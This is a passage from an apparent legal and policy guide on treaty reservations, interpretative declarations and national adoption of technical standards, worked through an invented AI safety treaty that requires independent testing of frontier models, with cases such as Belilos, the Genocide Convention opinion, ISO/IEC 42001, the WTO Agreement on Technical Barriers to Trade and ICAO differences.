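The Court considered the declaration's content as well as its title. The drafting history showed that the government had first planned a reservation and had consistently wanted to protect the cantons' administrative and judicial systems from a broad reading of Article 6. The Court concluded that Switzerland had meant to exclude certain proceedings from the article's scope, and judged the declaration by the Convention's rules on reservations. The government also argued that the other parties had accepted the declaration by staying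 silent, but the Court held that their silence did not prevent it from making its own assessment.

The declaration failed for two reasons. First, it was too vague for a reader to tell exactly which disputes it covered, or whether "ultimate control" included control of the facts. The government's explanations made its concern clear, but the Court held that they could not change what the declaration said.

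The second reason was that the Convention, in what was then Article 64, required a brief statement of the law that the reservation protected. Switzerland had supplied none. It argued that it would have had to list most of the provisions in 26 cantonal codes of criminal procedure and 26 of civil procedure, as well as hundreds of municipal rules. The Court answered that even important practical difficulties were no excuse, because the statement assured other parties that a reservation went no further than the state had declared. It held the declaration invalid and Switzerland still bound by the Convention.

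Even those who agreed on the outcome disputed the classification. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, had considered the declaration a mere interpretation. Judge Pinheiro Farinha disagreed with the Court on the same point in a separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). Oeter noted in *Die auslegende Erklärung der Schweiz zu Art. 6 Abs. 1 EMRK* (1988) that the judgment never expressly called the declaration a reservation.

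Switzerland tried to repair the declaration within three weeks by limiting it to civil cases, defining "ultimate control by the judiciary" as control over the application of the law, and asking the cantons to list the provisions concerned. Oeter doubted that a state could cure an invalid declaration afterwards. The attempt would also look doubtful under the Guide's later rules, because replacing an invalid reservation after ratification resembles making a late reservation, which any other party can block.

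The declaration had stood for more than thirteen years before the Court ruled on it. In an opinion available on Lexploria, a legal database, a judge later observed that nobody systematically checks the validity of reservations when a state ratifies the Convention. A government therefore should not treat a lack of objections as proof that its wording is sound.

*Belilos* is a limited precedent for AI treaties because the Court applied the European Convention's own clause on reservations, which is stricter than the Vienna Convention. If an AI treaty had no such clause, a reservation would not be invalid merely because it failed to name a domestic law. The ruling against vague reservations is easier to apply to AI treaties because the Guide contains a similar rule.

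### Vague limits and references to domestic law

Under the Guide, a state must word a reservation clearly enough for others to understand it and, in particular, to assess whether it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation that fails this requirement is problematic even if its aim is acceptable.

A reservation should name the article it limits and show how much of the obligation remains. A ruling on the African human rights charter, available through the human rights institute IHRDA, dealt with a reservation to Article 8, on freedom of conscience and religion, that referred to Islamic law in general. The adjudicators did not treat this generality as automatic proof of incompatibility. But because the wording did not show how much of the obligation remained, they found it hard, if not impossible, to judge whether the reservation was compatible with the charter.

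Some states have gone further and made a whole treaty subject to their own law. A report for the UN committee on discrimination against women (CEDAW, 1997) cites Malaysia, which joined the women's rights convention on the understanding that the treaty did not conflict with Islamic sharia or the Malaysian constitution. Another government would have to know both bodies of law in detail to work out what Malaysia had promised, and might still disagree with Malaysian courts.

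Calling such a limit an interpretation makes little difference. In 2000 the UN Human Rights Committee criticised Kuwait's "interpretative declarations" to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in comments collected in *Reservations and Declarations*. Kuwait had made basic guarantees, including equality between men and women, subject to limits set by its own law. The Committee considered these limits so broad that they undermined the object and purpose of the entire Covenant.

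The Guide allows a state to protect domestic law by reservation. Its guideline on this covers specific rules in force when the state makes the reservation, and the reservation must not affect an essential element of the treaty or its general tenor. A government can thus protect an existing secrecy statute, but the guideline gives it no basis for protecting laws its parliament passes later. Without that restriction, the state could reduce its treaty obligations at any time by changing its own law.

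### Four drafts for an invented treaty

The treaty in this example is invented. Its Article 5 requires each party to ensure that an independent evaluator tests every frontier model before release. "Release" means first use outside the developer's test environment, so it includes use by an army. According to the preamble, the parties want to prevent developers from releasing dangerous models based on their own assurances. The treaty has no rule on reservations, so a reservation only has to be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The government with the classified models is considering four statements.

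**Draft 1: "We will apply Article 5 subject to national law."**

This is a reservation, because it limits the duty to test to whatever domestic law permits. It is unlikely to stand, because other parties cannot tell which models would be exempt from testing or why, and the government could widen the exception by passing a new statute. The draft would also let the government use domestic law as an excuse for not complying, which Article 27 of the Vienna Convention rules out.

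To mend it, officials have to find the law they are worried about. Suppose it turns out to be a health records act that forbids hospitals to show patient files to outsiders, and that evaluators might ask for the files used to train a medical model. The government could then write:

> Article 5 does not require a developer to disclose identifiable patient records to an evaluator, to the extent that section 14 of the Health Records Act, in force on the date of ratification, forbids it. The developer will give the evaluator anonymised records instead.

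This is still a reservation, but a far better one, because an outsider can look up section 14 and the evaluator still tests the model. Its weak point is the quality of the anonymised records. The evaluator would learn little from a test that depended on details removed from them.

The search may also turn up no conflict. The officials may have meant only that a national testing act would put Article 5 into effect. In that case, they can drop the draft or declare that the government "will implement Article 5 through the Testing Act". Such a statement is neither a reservation nor an interpretative declaration.

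**Draft 2: "Article 5 does not apply to models built solely for classified defence use."**

This is also a reservation, and it has a fair chance of being considered valid. It exempts only a limited category and leaves commercial models covered. The preamble is mainly about developers who vouch for their own products, which is quite different from an army testing a system for its own use.

The objection to this exception is that classifying a dangerous military model does not make it less dangerous. The objection would be much stronger if the treaty's preamble also named loss of control over AI systems as a risk to prevent. It would be stronger still if the defence ministry owned most of the country's frontier models, because the exception would then cover most of what the country had promised to test.

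The word "solely" helps, but the draft leaves two gaps. A contractor might build a model for the army and later sell a version to banks, and someone could argue that the model was still "built" for defence. The draft also provides no other check on the models it exempts. A mended version could read:

> Article 5 does not apply to a model that the armed forces, or a contractor acting for them, develop and use solely for defence purposes classified under section 6 of the Defence Secrets Act, as in force on the date of ratification. A unit of the defence ministry that takes no part in developing such models will test each one before its first use. Article 5 applies in full before any other use of the model or of a version derived from it. The government will review this reservation by 31 December 2030 and every three years after that.

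The revised text identifies the exempt models by their use. A technical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would be easier to measure but would quickly become outdated. As developers learned to get more out of the same computing power, the threshold could eventually exempt models far more capable than anyone had in mind at ratification.

**Draft 3: "We understand 'independent evaluator' to include a government institute with no ties to the developer."**

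If the treaty does not define "independent", this statement is an interpretative declaration. The government may make it because the treaty does not prohibit such declarations. Other parties may still reject the government's reading, and a court that agreed with them could hold that tests by the institute did not satisfy Article 5.

The reading is plausible for a private developer, because the preamble addresses developers assessing themselves. It is much weaker for a company that the state owns or heavily funds, because the institute and the developer would then answer to the same government.

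The declaration would become a reservation if the treaty defined an independent evaluator as one independent of both developers and governments, because it would then contradict the text. This would be true even if the government honestly believed that its institute was just as good.

The government can improve the draft by defining "no ties". It could specify that the institute has its own budget, holds no shares in developers, takes no instructions on individual results and does not test models from state-owned companies. These details make the interpretation easier to accept and show other parties what kind of body will do the testing.

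**Draft 4: "We consent to be bound only if 'independent evaluator' includes such an institute."**

The added condition turns the same reading into a conditional interpretative declaration, so the rules on the form and timing of reservations apply, as does the object-and-purpose test.

The declaration would probably pass that test under this treaty, because someone other than the developer would still examine every model. It would not be permitted under a treaty that banned reservations, though the unconditional version could be. The condition also gives other parties a reason to respond formally to a statement they might otherwise have left unanswered.

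If the government could accept losing the argument, it should delete the condition. If it could not, because the institute is the only evaluator it can afford, it should try to settle the point before ratifying. The parties could adopt an agreed interpretation or add a definition to the treaty. They might also all approve the government's declaration after it is made, which under the Guide may amount to an agreement on what the term means. Unanimous approval would protect the government better than a condition, but the government cannot count on getting it.

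### A drafting checklist

Alain Pellet, who led the International Law Commission's work on the Guide, proposed in 2011 that states making a reservation should explain its scope, why they need it and how it affects their compliance. They should also indicate whether they plan to narrow or withdraw it on a schedule. Pellet's draft recommendation, which the International Law Commission reproduces, fits well with the lessons of *Belilos*. A drafter can apply both by checking that the statement contains five things:

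1. **The article.** Name the provision, and the paragraph if possible. A limit on the whole treaty needs a precise description of the one respect in which it applies.
2. **The domestic rule.** Cite the section of the statute or constitution and specify that it is in force on the date of ratification. If no rule exists, give the practical or policy reason instead of referring to national law in general.
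3. **The extent of the limit.** Describe which models, bodies or activities it covers and when the treaty applies to them again. Someone outside the government should be able to decide a borderline case from the text alone.
4. **The substitute measure.** Explain what the state will do in place of the duty it is limiting. It should promise only what it can deliver, because other parties may hold it to the obligation as the reservation modifies it.
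5. **The review date.** Set a date by which the government will decide whether it still needs the limit, and name the responsible ministry in the domestic file. A review date is safer than an expiry date, since a government that let a reservation expire and then wanted to extend it would probably need the other parties' acquiescence, as with any late reservation.

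## How other states respond and what the limitation then does

The effect of a reservation depends largely on how the other parties to the treaty respond. Each can accept it, object to it, or refuse to have any treaty relations with the reserving state, so its effect can differ from country to country.

### The twelve months after notification

The depositary circulates the reservation but does not decide whether it is acceptable. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has not objected within twelve months of being notified counts as having accepted the reservation. A state that joins the treaty later can object until the day it consents to be bound. For example, if the depositary circulates a reservation on 1 March 2028, existing parties have until 1 March 2029 to object, and a country that ratifies in 2031 can still object on the day it ratifies.

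Under the International Law Commission's Guide to Practice, a state cannot withdraw its acceptance of a reservation, and a late objection lacks some of the effects of a timely one. A foreign ministry that overlooks a depositary's notice until the deadline has passed therefore loses the chance to object with full effect. Interpretative declarations do not carry this risk, because silence alone does not amount to approval and other states can respond at any time.

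The reserving state becomes a party once at least one other state has accepted its reservation. Silence can take up to a year to count as acceptance, so the state may have to wait unless a friendly government accepts in writing. The Guide allows the depositary to count the reserving state earlier towards the number of ratifications the treaty needs, if no state that has already ratified is opposed.

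Some treaties follow other rules. A reservation that the treaty expressly authorises, such as the federal reservation in the Council of Europe's AI convention, normally needs no acceptance by other states. If only a few states negotiated a treaty and each joined on the understanding that all would apply the whole text, every party must accept a reservation. A pact among the handful of countries with leading AI developers might well fall under this rule, in which case a single objection would keep the reserving state out. If a treaty sets up an international organisation, such as an AI inspectorate, the organisation's competent body must accept the reservation.

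### The Genocide Convention opinion

The general rule used to be unanimity, meaning that a reservation stood only if no party objected. A state whose reservation drew even one objection had to drop it or stay out of the treaty. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, followed this rule based on a report that its Council adopted in 1927, and the UN Secretary-General then took over the practice. States in the Americas had a different practice, which let a state join even if others objected to its reservation.

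The two approaches conflicted over the Genocide Convention of 1948, which has no clause on reservations. Several states attached reservations, others objected, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), which the judges adopted by seven votes to five, concluded that a state could be a party despite an objection if its reservation was compatible with the Convention's object and purpose, but not otherwise.

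The majority reasoned from the Convention's purpose. The Assembly had wanted as many states as possible to join, and excluding one over a minor reservation would have narrowed the Convention's reach and weakened its moral authority. The Assembly had also settled the text by majority votes, which can leave outvoted states in need of reservations, and some delegations had announced before the final vote that they could join only with reservations. But the Court did not think the parties would have given up the Convention's aim out of a "vain desire to secure as many participants as possible". It therefore made compatibility with that aim the test for both making a reservation and objecting to one.

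It rejected the argument that sovereignty entitles a state to make any reservation it likes. It also denied that unanimity had become a rule of international law, because the League's practice was administrative and states had objected to reservations too rarely for such a rule to develop.

The test's weakness is that each state applies it for itself, so one government may regard the reserving state as a party while its neighbour does not. The International Court of Justice acknowledged that the disadvantages of such disagreement were real and remarked that a clause on reservations could have prevented them. Negotiators of an AI treaty could include such a clause.

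The Court limited its answer to the Genocide Convention, but in 1969 states adopted a similar approach for treaties in general in the Vienna Convention. They also reversed the Court's 1951 presumption that an objection would normally stop the treaty from operating between the two states concerned. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty operates between them unless the objecting state definitely says that it should not. A state can therefore object without giving up treaty relations with the other state.

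### State R and its three partners

In the invented treaty from the drafting examples, Article 5 requires an independent evaluator to test every frontier model before release. State R, the government with the classified models, ratifies with the improved version of its defence reservation. Under this reservation, a separate unit of the defence ministry, rather than an outside evaluator, will test models that the armed forces use solely for classified defence purposes. For this example, the reservation is valid.

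State A does nothing for twelve months and so accepts the reservation. State B objects in time but says nothing about treaty relations, which makes its reply a simple objection. State C objects and adds that it does not want the treaty to be in force between itself and R. C has to say so before the treaty would otherwise take effect between them. B could not do the same a year later, because a state cannot end treaty relations by widening its objection.

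Article 21 then produces the following results.

| Pair | Is the treaty in force between them? | Commercial models | Classified defence models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and A | Yes | Each owes the other an independent test | R owes A a test by the ministry's unit; by default, A may do the same towards R |
| R and B | Yes | Each owes the other an independent test | Neither owes the other a test |
| R and C | No | Neither owes the other anything | Neither owes the other anything |
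| A and B, A and C, B and C | Yes | Each owes the other an independent test | Each owes the other an independent test |

In the second row, B objected but ended up with less than A, which stayed silent. This is because R's reservation replaces one duty with another. By staying silent, A accepted the reservation and gained a right to the replacement. B's objection stops the replacement from taking effect between B and R, but it does not restore the original duty, because R never agreed to that duty. If R had offered no test, A and B would have been in the same position.

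In practice B loses little. R has promised A the ministry tests, which make B safer too. B has also put its disapproval on record, which may matter if a court later has to decide what is essential to the treaty.

C loses more by objecting, because it can no longer demand that R have its commercial models tested, although it never had a complaint about those. Refusing treaty relations under a safety treaty makes sense mainly when the objecting state considers the reservation so damaging that the reserving state's membership would be a sham.

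### Why withholding the same duty does little

Reservations normally work in both directions, so if a state drops a duty, its partners may drop the same duty towards it. This prospect is supposed to keep reservations modest, and it can work well where states exchange benefits. For example, a country that reserves the right to tax foreign diplomats' cars should expect other countries to tax its own diplomats' cars.

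Safety tests are different because A cannot test a model for B and C but leave it untested for R. By default, A no longer owes R outside tests of its classified models, but it still owes them to B and C. Even if B and C released it from that duty, A would gain nothing by running an unexamined system in its own army, close to its own population.

Under the Guide, a reservation to a duty that is by its nature not reciprocal leaves the other parties' duties unchanged. If that guideline covers safety tests, as seems likely, A does not have even the theoretical freedom shown in the table.

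The Court had made a similar point about the Genocide Convention in 1951. It said that states had only a common interest in such a treaty and none of their own, so there was no "perfect contractual balance" between rights and duties to maintain. An AI treaty would fit that description less well. If R exempted its commercial developers, they could release models sooner and more cheaply than competitors in A, which would give A an interest of its own. Retaliation would still be a poor remedy, because A would be allowing more untested models in response to R's.

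Objecting states have more leverage when a treaty also contains benefits that they can withhold from one country. Suppose Article 7 of the invented treaty obliges parties to accept each other's test certificates, so that a company needs only one test to sell its model in all of them. B might fear that R's developers will turn exempt military models into commercial products. It could object to R's reservation and declare that it will not accept R's certificates. The Guide permits such an objection if the extra provision is sufficiently linked to the one R reserved and if the treaty's object and purpose survives between the two states. R can respond within twelve months by refusing treaty relations with B altogether.

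However, B cannot use an objection to require R to comply with Article 5 in full, because a state that makes a valid reservation does not have to apply the treaty without it.

### When the reservation is invalid

Now suppose R files a much broader reservation: "Article 5 does not apply to R." Independent testing is the main point of the treaty, so this reservation almost certainly fails the object-and-purpose test. Under the Guide, an invalid reservation has no legal effect, even though A accepted it by staying silent. R has therefore ratified the treaty but refused its central requirement, and there are three main views of what it is then bound by.

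#### General Comment 24 and the replies

The dispute became heated over the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. By November 1994, 46 of its 127 parties had made a total of 150 reservations, according to the Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994). The Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, argued that the Vienna Convention's system of objections worked poorly for human rights treaties, because these treaties protect individuals and states have little reason to object to one another's reservations. It concluded that it had to assess reservations itself, and that an unacceptable reservation would generally be severable, meaning that the state would remain bound by the whole Covenant without the reservation.

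Three governments that had their own reservations to defend replied. The United States (1995) was particularly concerned about the Committee's claim to legal authority over reservations, and accused the Committee of appearing to reject the established rules of treaty interpretation. It regarded its reservations as an integral part of its consent, so if one of them proved ineffective, its whole ratification might be nullified.

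France started from the same premise, that a reservation is a condition of a state's consent. It concluded that if the condition is unacceptable, the consent is invalid and the state is not a party.

The United Kingdom was prepared to consider severance in some cases, but only if severance removed both the reservation and the part of the treaty it concerned. In its view, removing the reservation alone would bind a state to a rule it had never accepted. It also held that a state whose reservation was fundamentally incompatible with taking part in the treaty would not be a party at all until it withdrew the reservation.

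#### The three answers applied to State R

If R is bound without its reservation, it must have every frontier model tested, including its army's. This gives the other parties the treaty they signed, but it also imposes on R a duty that its parliament expressly declined, and R may respond by leaving. Trinidad and Tobago did so in a comparable dispute. In 1998 it joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, with a reservation excluding prisoners under sentence of death. The Committee set the reservation aside in 1999 and took up a condemned prisoner's complaint. The government withdrew from the protocol the following year, which took the complaint procedure away from everyone in the country, including condemned prisoners.

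If R is bound by everything except Article 5, its consent is fully respected, but its invalid reservation has the same effect as a valid one. Failing the object-and-purpose test then has no consequence. Any state could join the testing treaty without doing the testing and still keep its seat at the parties' meetings.

If R is not bound at all, nobody has forced anything on it and the treaty keeps its meaning. But R is also freed from the duties it was willing to perform, such as reporting serious incidents. Other governments may discover this only years later, after they have shared sensitive findings with R as a fellow party. If R's ratification was one of the minimum number needed for entry into force, they may even have to ask whether the treaty ever took effect.

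#### The compromise of 2011

Under guideline 4.5.3 of the Guide, whether a state with an invalid reservation is bound by the treaty depends on what the state intended. The Commission presumes that the state is bound without its reservation, unless it has expressed a contrary intention or one is otherwise established. The state may also declare at any time that it does not wish to be bound on those terms. If a monitoring body has found the reservation invalid, any such declaration should come within twelve months of the finding.

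A practical argument for the presumption is that a government that ratifies a treaty usually wants to be a party, and may prefer losing its reservation to losing its membership. In *Belilos*, Switzerland regarded itself as bound by the European Convention whether or not its declaration was valid. The presumption is much less convincing for R, whose reservation removes the treaty's central duty. Its partners could argue that R wanted to be a party, but R could answer that it never wanted to join a treaty that imposed that duty on it.

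States had disagreed about the question for years, and the International Law Commission looked for a compromise. According to its *Summary record of the 3124th meeting* (2011), an earlier proposal from the human rights treaty bodies would have kept a state bound unless it had "incontrovertibly" established a contrary intention. The Commission left that word out because it considered the test too strict. Its members also discussed whether the nature of a treaty should affect the presumption that a state remains bound, but they could not agree on how to describe their position and deleted the sentence about it. It is therefore uncertain whether the presumption would be as strong for an AI safety treaty as for a human rights treaty.

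The guideline may also go beyond existing law. When the International Law Commission debated a draft in 2010, one member, Georg Nolte, pointed out that the draft's own commentary treated the presumption as partly new. A United Nations summary of a later debate among governments records support for treating invalid reservations as void, but also the opinion that this did not necessarily reflect state practice. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal's *Habemus guidam*, lawyers in common-law countries tend to start from the opposite presumption, that a reservation is an essential condition of consent and the state has not joined without it.

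Under guideline 4.5.3, R is presumed to be bound by Article 5 in full if it does nothing after the ruling, but it is not a party to the treaty if it objects. A well-advised government will anticipate this and state in its instrument of ratification that its consent depends on the reservation, which would defeat the presumption from the start. Other states should treat such a statement as a warning and raise the matter before they come to rely on R's membership.

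All of this also assumes that someone rules on whether the reservation is valid. If the invented treaty has no court or monitoring body, B may consider R fully bound, C may consider R not a party, and R may act as though its reservation were valid. Negotiators can avoid this by having the treaty name a body to decide and state what happens if a reservation is invalid.

### Withdrawing a reservation

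A state can withdraw a reservation at any time by written notice, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The withdrawal takes effect towards each party when that party receives the notice. The full duty then applies, so R should have its evaluators, security clearances and any necessary statute ready before it sends the notice. R can also name a later starting date if, for example, its testing arrangements will open in nine months.

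If R withdrew its limitation, every row of the table that involves R would change. R would owe A and B an independent test of its classified models. The treaty would also come into force between R and C, because C's reason for refusing would be gone.

In a partial withdrawal, R gives up some of the exemption and keeps the rest. It might open the military's logistics and translation models to outside evaluators but not its weapons systems. B's objection would still apply to what remained, unless it had concerned only the part that R gave up. Other states could not make new objections in response to the withdrawal unless it discriminated between them. If R admitted evaluators from A but not from B, for example, B could object to the change.

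States can also withdraw objections. If B withdraws its objection, the Guide presumes that B accepts the reservation, and B then gains the right to the ministry tests that A has had all along. B can therefore offer to withdraw its objection as part of a negotiation.

### How objecting states obtain withdrawals

Alain Pellet coined the term "reservations dialogue" for the informal exchanges that surround a reservation. Other states question the reserving government, explain their doubts and press it to narrow or drop the limit. Many of these exchanges are neither acceptances nor objections and have no fixed form. In an annex to the Guide, the International Law Commission recommends that critics give reasons and ask for clarification where needed, and that the reserving state take their concerns into account as far as possible.

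Pellet also proposed a panel of ten government experts to help states resolve disagreements over reservations. States could agree in advance to be bound by its proposals. Some members of the Commission had doubts, but its recommendations to the General Assembly did include mechanisms of assistance. The Cambridge International Law Journal questioned the use of 179 guidelines if states still needed a dialogue and a group of experts to settle their conflicts. The guidelines do at least set out what happens if the talks fail. The World Health Organization's health regulations rely less on separate exchanges because they let states review reservations collectively.

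Pressure from other parties can lead a state to withdraw its reservations, as it did with Pakistan and the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. When Pakistan ratified the covenant in June 2010, it accepted the right to life, the ban on torture and the freedoms of religion and expression only as far as they were not repugnant to its constitution and sharia law. It also refused to recognise the Human Rights Committee's power to review its reports. More than twenty states objected, many arguing that the wording was too general to show what Pakistan had agreed to. In September 2011 Pakistan withdrew most of the reservations, including the one on reporting.

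Pakistan kept narrower limits on equality between men and women and on political participation. For political participation, it now cited two articles of its constitution, which reserve the offices of president and prime minister for Muslims. Critics could still reject that limit, but they could look up what it covered. The objections were probably not the only cause of the change, since Pakistan was also seeking EU tariff preferences that depended on its joining human rights treaties.

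B could approach R in the same way, using the review of the exemption that R promised in its reservation to carry out by 31 December 2030. Well before then, B might ask how many models the ministry's unit has tested, whether the unit has ever stopped one from entering service, and which of the exempt systems a cleared outside evaluator could examine without learning military secrets. If R opened those systems to outside testing, B could withdraw its objection in return.

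## Adopting technical standards with notified national differences

Some AI safety rules will reach our government as technical standards, which it can adopt without ratifying a treaty. Each country decides how much of a standard to adopt and usually declares its changes as notified differences. Other governments can then respond, for instance by refusing to rely on the country's test certificates.

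### Identical, modified and not equivalent adoptions

National standards bodies follow a common guide, Guide 21, when they adopt an international standard. The relevant part is ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005). It is still current and, according to its catalogue entry, was last confirmed in October 2023. The guide sorts national versions into three degrees of correspondence.

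| Degree | Label | Permitted changes | Counts as adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | IDT | Small editorial ones, such as a new title or a corrected misprint | Yes |
| Modified | MOD | Technical ones, if the national body marks and explains them and the two texts remain easy to compare | Yes |
| Not equivalent | NEQ | Any, including changes that the national body has not clearly marked | No |

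A company that complies with an identical adoption also complies with the original, and the reverse. Neither is guaranteed with a modified one.

Whether a national standard counts as "modified" or "not equivalent" depends largely on disclosure. Suppose two countries add the same extra test to a standard, but only one lists the addition and gives a reason for it. Under Guide 21, that country has adopted the standard in modified form, while the other country's version is "not equivalent" and does not count as an adoption.

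The national body marks its deviations by putting the label after the title and listing each change, with the reason for it, in the foreword or an annex. It also flags the affected clauses, for example with a bar in the margin. ISO/IEC recommend starting each entry in the list with "Add", "Replace" or "Delete". In one of their examples, the international standard sets 25 °C and 75 per cent humidity for tests of gold coatings in industrial air. An imaginary country replaces these with 40 °C and 80 per cent to reflect its hot, damp climate.

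If the international text refers to a second standard and the national body substitutes a document that differs from it, that change alone makes the adoption "modified" rather than "identical". An AI testing standard would probably take its definitions from another document, so a country that substituted its own definition of "serious incident" would have to declare the change.

According to the guide, labelling deviations tends to eliminate them, because people keep asking whether a visible deviation is still necessary. A hidden one may remain long after its justification has gone.

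The label "MOD" does not show whether a national version has stricter requirements than the original, looser ones, or an alternative of equal status. In another of the guide's examples, a country drops reinforced tyres from a set of safety tests. A buyer who checked only the label in the catalogue could not distinguish that country's version from one that had doubled the number of tests.

### National versions of ISO/IEC 42001

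ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and impacts of its systems, and audits itself, but the standard does not set any threshold that its models must meet.

China issued its version on 28 November 2024 as a voluntary ("recommended") national standard. In a reseller's draft translation, the foreword to *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024) describes the text as "equivalent" to ISO/IEC 42001. "Equivalent" is not one of Guide 21's labels, but the only change listed is a shorter title, which the guide allows in an identical adoption. Checking this can be expensive, as the reseller was asking US$914 for a full English translation in January 2026.

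Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in February 2024, according to *Spotlight on*, Standards Australia's introduction to the Australian edition. The Singapore Standards eShop's catalogue entry, *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024), labels Singapore's edition IDT, meaning identical to the international standard.

In March 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the text without modification for their members in 34 countries, which include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye as well as the EU countries. The members had until September to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), which reprints these terms, came out in May.

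None of these bodies declared a technical deviation, probably because the standard lets each organisation decide how much control its own AI systems need, which leaves little to deviate from. A standard with a fixed test or a reporting deadline would be harder to adopt unchanged. National bodies do sometimes modify management standards. Standards New Zealand's *DZ ISO/IEC 42001:2025* (2025), the catalogue page for a draft New Zealand adoption, also lists a "MOD" (modified) version of an ISO guide to energy management.

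A country can also borrow from an international standard without adopting it. China's *GB/T 46347-2025* (2025), on managing AI risks, is based mainly on the country's general risk-management standard and incorporates the process described in ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk. A foreign reader has to compare such a text with the original clause by clause to find the differences.

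### The EU's separate standard for the AI Act

Although Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, a company cannot use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have a quality management system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match this requirement. The Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC for a new standard.

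The difference in purpose shows in the texts. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly and meet the requirements that apply to it. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has an annex on estimating the risk and impact for the people affected. Another annex maps the draft to ISO/IEC 42001, so companies that already use the international standard have less work to do in comparing the two.

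CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It was the first standard written to support the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Authorities must now presume that a provider who follows a listed standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

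Writing its own standard took the EU longer than adopting an existing one would have. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly to leave time for the standards, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Few governments have the resources to do this. If a smaller country wrote its own standard, its companies would also have to run two systems, one for the home market and one for customers abroad who ask for ISO/IEC 42001.

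### Trade rules on departing from a standard

Guide 21 does not cover laws. When a government makes a standard compulsory for products, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies. The agreement calls such a law a technical regulation. Three of the agreement's provisions deal with departures from international standards.

Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective. The agreement lists national security and the protection of human health or safety among these objectives.

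Under Article 2.5, a member whose regulation may significantly affect trade must justify it when another member asks. A regulation that pursues one of the listed objectives and follows the relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can rebut this presumption.

Article 2.9 applies when a proposed regulation may significantly affect trade and either departs from the international standard or has no such standard to follow. The government must publish a notice and notify the other members through the WTO while it can still change the draft. If asked, it must supply the text and, where possible, identify the parts that deviate from the standard. It must also allow reasonable time for comments. The WTO committee in charge recommends at least 60 days.

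The leading dispute on Article 2.4 was over an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. The international food standard let Peru sell a Pacific species as sardines with a qualifying word, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. It also held that the complaining country has to show that the international standard would be effective and appropriate for the other side's objective. A country that challenged the EU over AI would therefore have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 could achieve the AI Act's objectives. The Commission's argument about mismatched goals and definitions addresses that point, but no WTO panel has tested it.

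Two features of the agreement limit its use for frontier AI. First, it covers only goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet may count as a service. The EU still notified its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021, a cautious choice, since the law also covers AI built into machines and medical devices.

The agreement also does little to prevent weak rules. Its purpose is to protect exporters from needless burdens, and exporters rarely complain that a foreign safety rule is too lenient. A government that adopted only half of an international test could technically breach Article 2.4 without giving any other country a commercial reason to object.

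Under Article 10.8 of the agreement, our government can withhold information about its classified models if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

### Civil aviation: comply or report

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) runs the oldest large system of notified differences. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, may depart from the standard without permission as long as it reports the difference.

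1. ICAO's Council, which has 36 member states, adopts or amends a standard by a two-thirds vote.
2. All ICAO members then have a few months to register disapproval. The amendment fails only if a majority of them do.
3. Each state compares the new text with its own rules and reports either compliance or its differences.
4. ICAO makes the differences known to the other states.
5. The state updates its entry when its rules change.

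Steps 2 and 3 have separate deadlines. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025), a letter on aeronautical information, set deadlines of 4 August 2025 for states to disapprove of a text adopted on 2 April and 27 October for them to report differences. Disapproval does not count as a report, so a state that votes against a standard and is outvoted must still file its differences like every other state.

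States sort their differences into three categories. The European Commission (2025) describes two of them in a proposal on aviation emissions. Category A is for national rules that are stricter than ICAO's, and category B is for rules that differ in character or achieve the same result by other means. Category C covers rules that are less protective, and standards that the state has implemented only in part or not at all. A foreign reader can see from the category how a national rule compares with the international standard, which the label "MOD" does not show.

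The EU's notices on aviation's carbon-offsetting scheme, excerpted by EU Monitor, show how specific an entry can be. One names the ICAO paragraph, cites the article of EU law that differs from it, and explains what happens to operators with less than 3,000 tonnes to offset over three years.

The Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise a foreign airworthiness certificate or pilot's licence only if it was issued under requirements at least as high as ICAO's minimum standards. Other states can therefore treat a category C difference as a warning to check whether the certificates or licences it affects meet that condition.

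#### How completely states report

By 2024, 188 of ICAO's 193 member states had notified differences through its electronic system, according to an ICAO presentation for a workshop in Malaysia (ICAO, 2025). This count includes any state that reported at least one difference, even if it overlooked many others.

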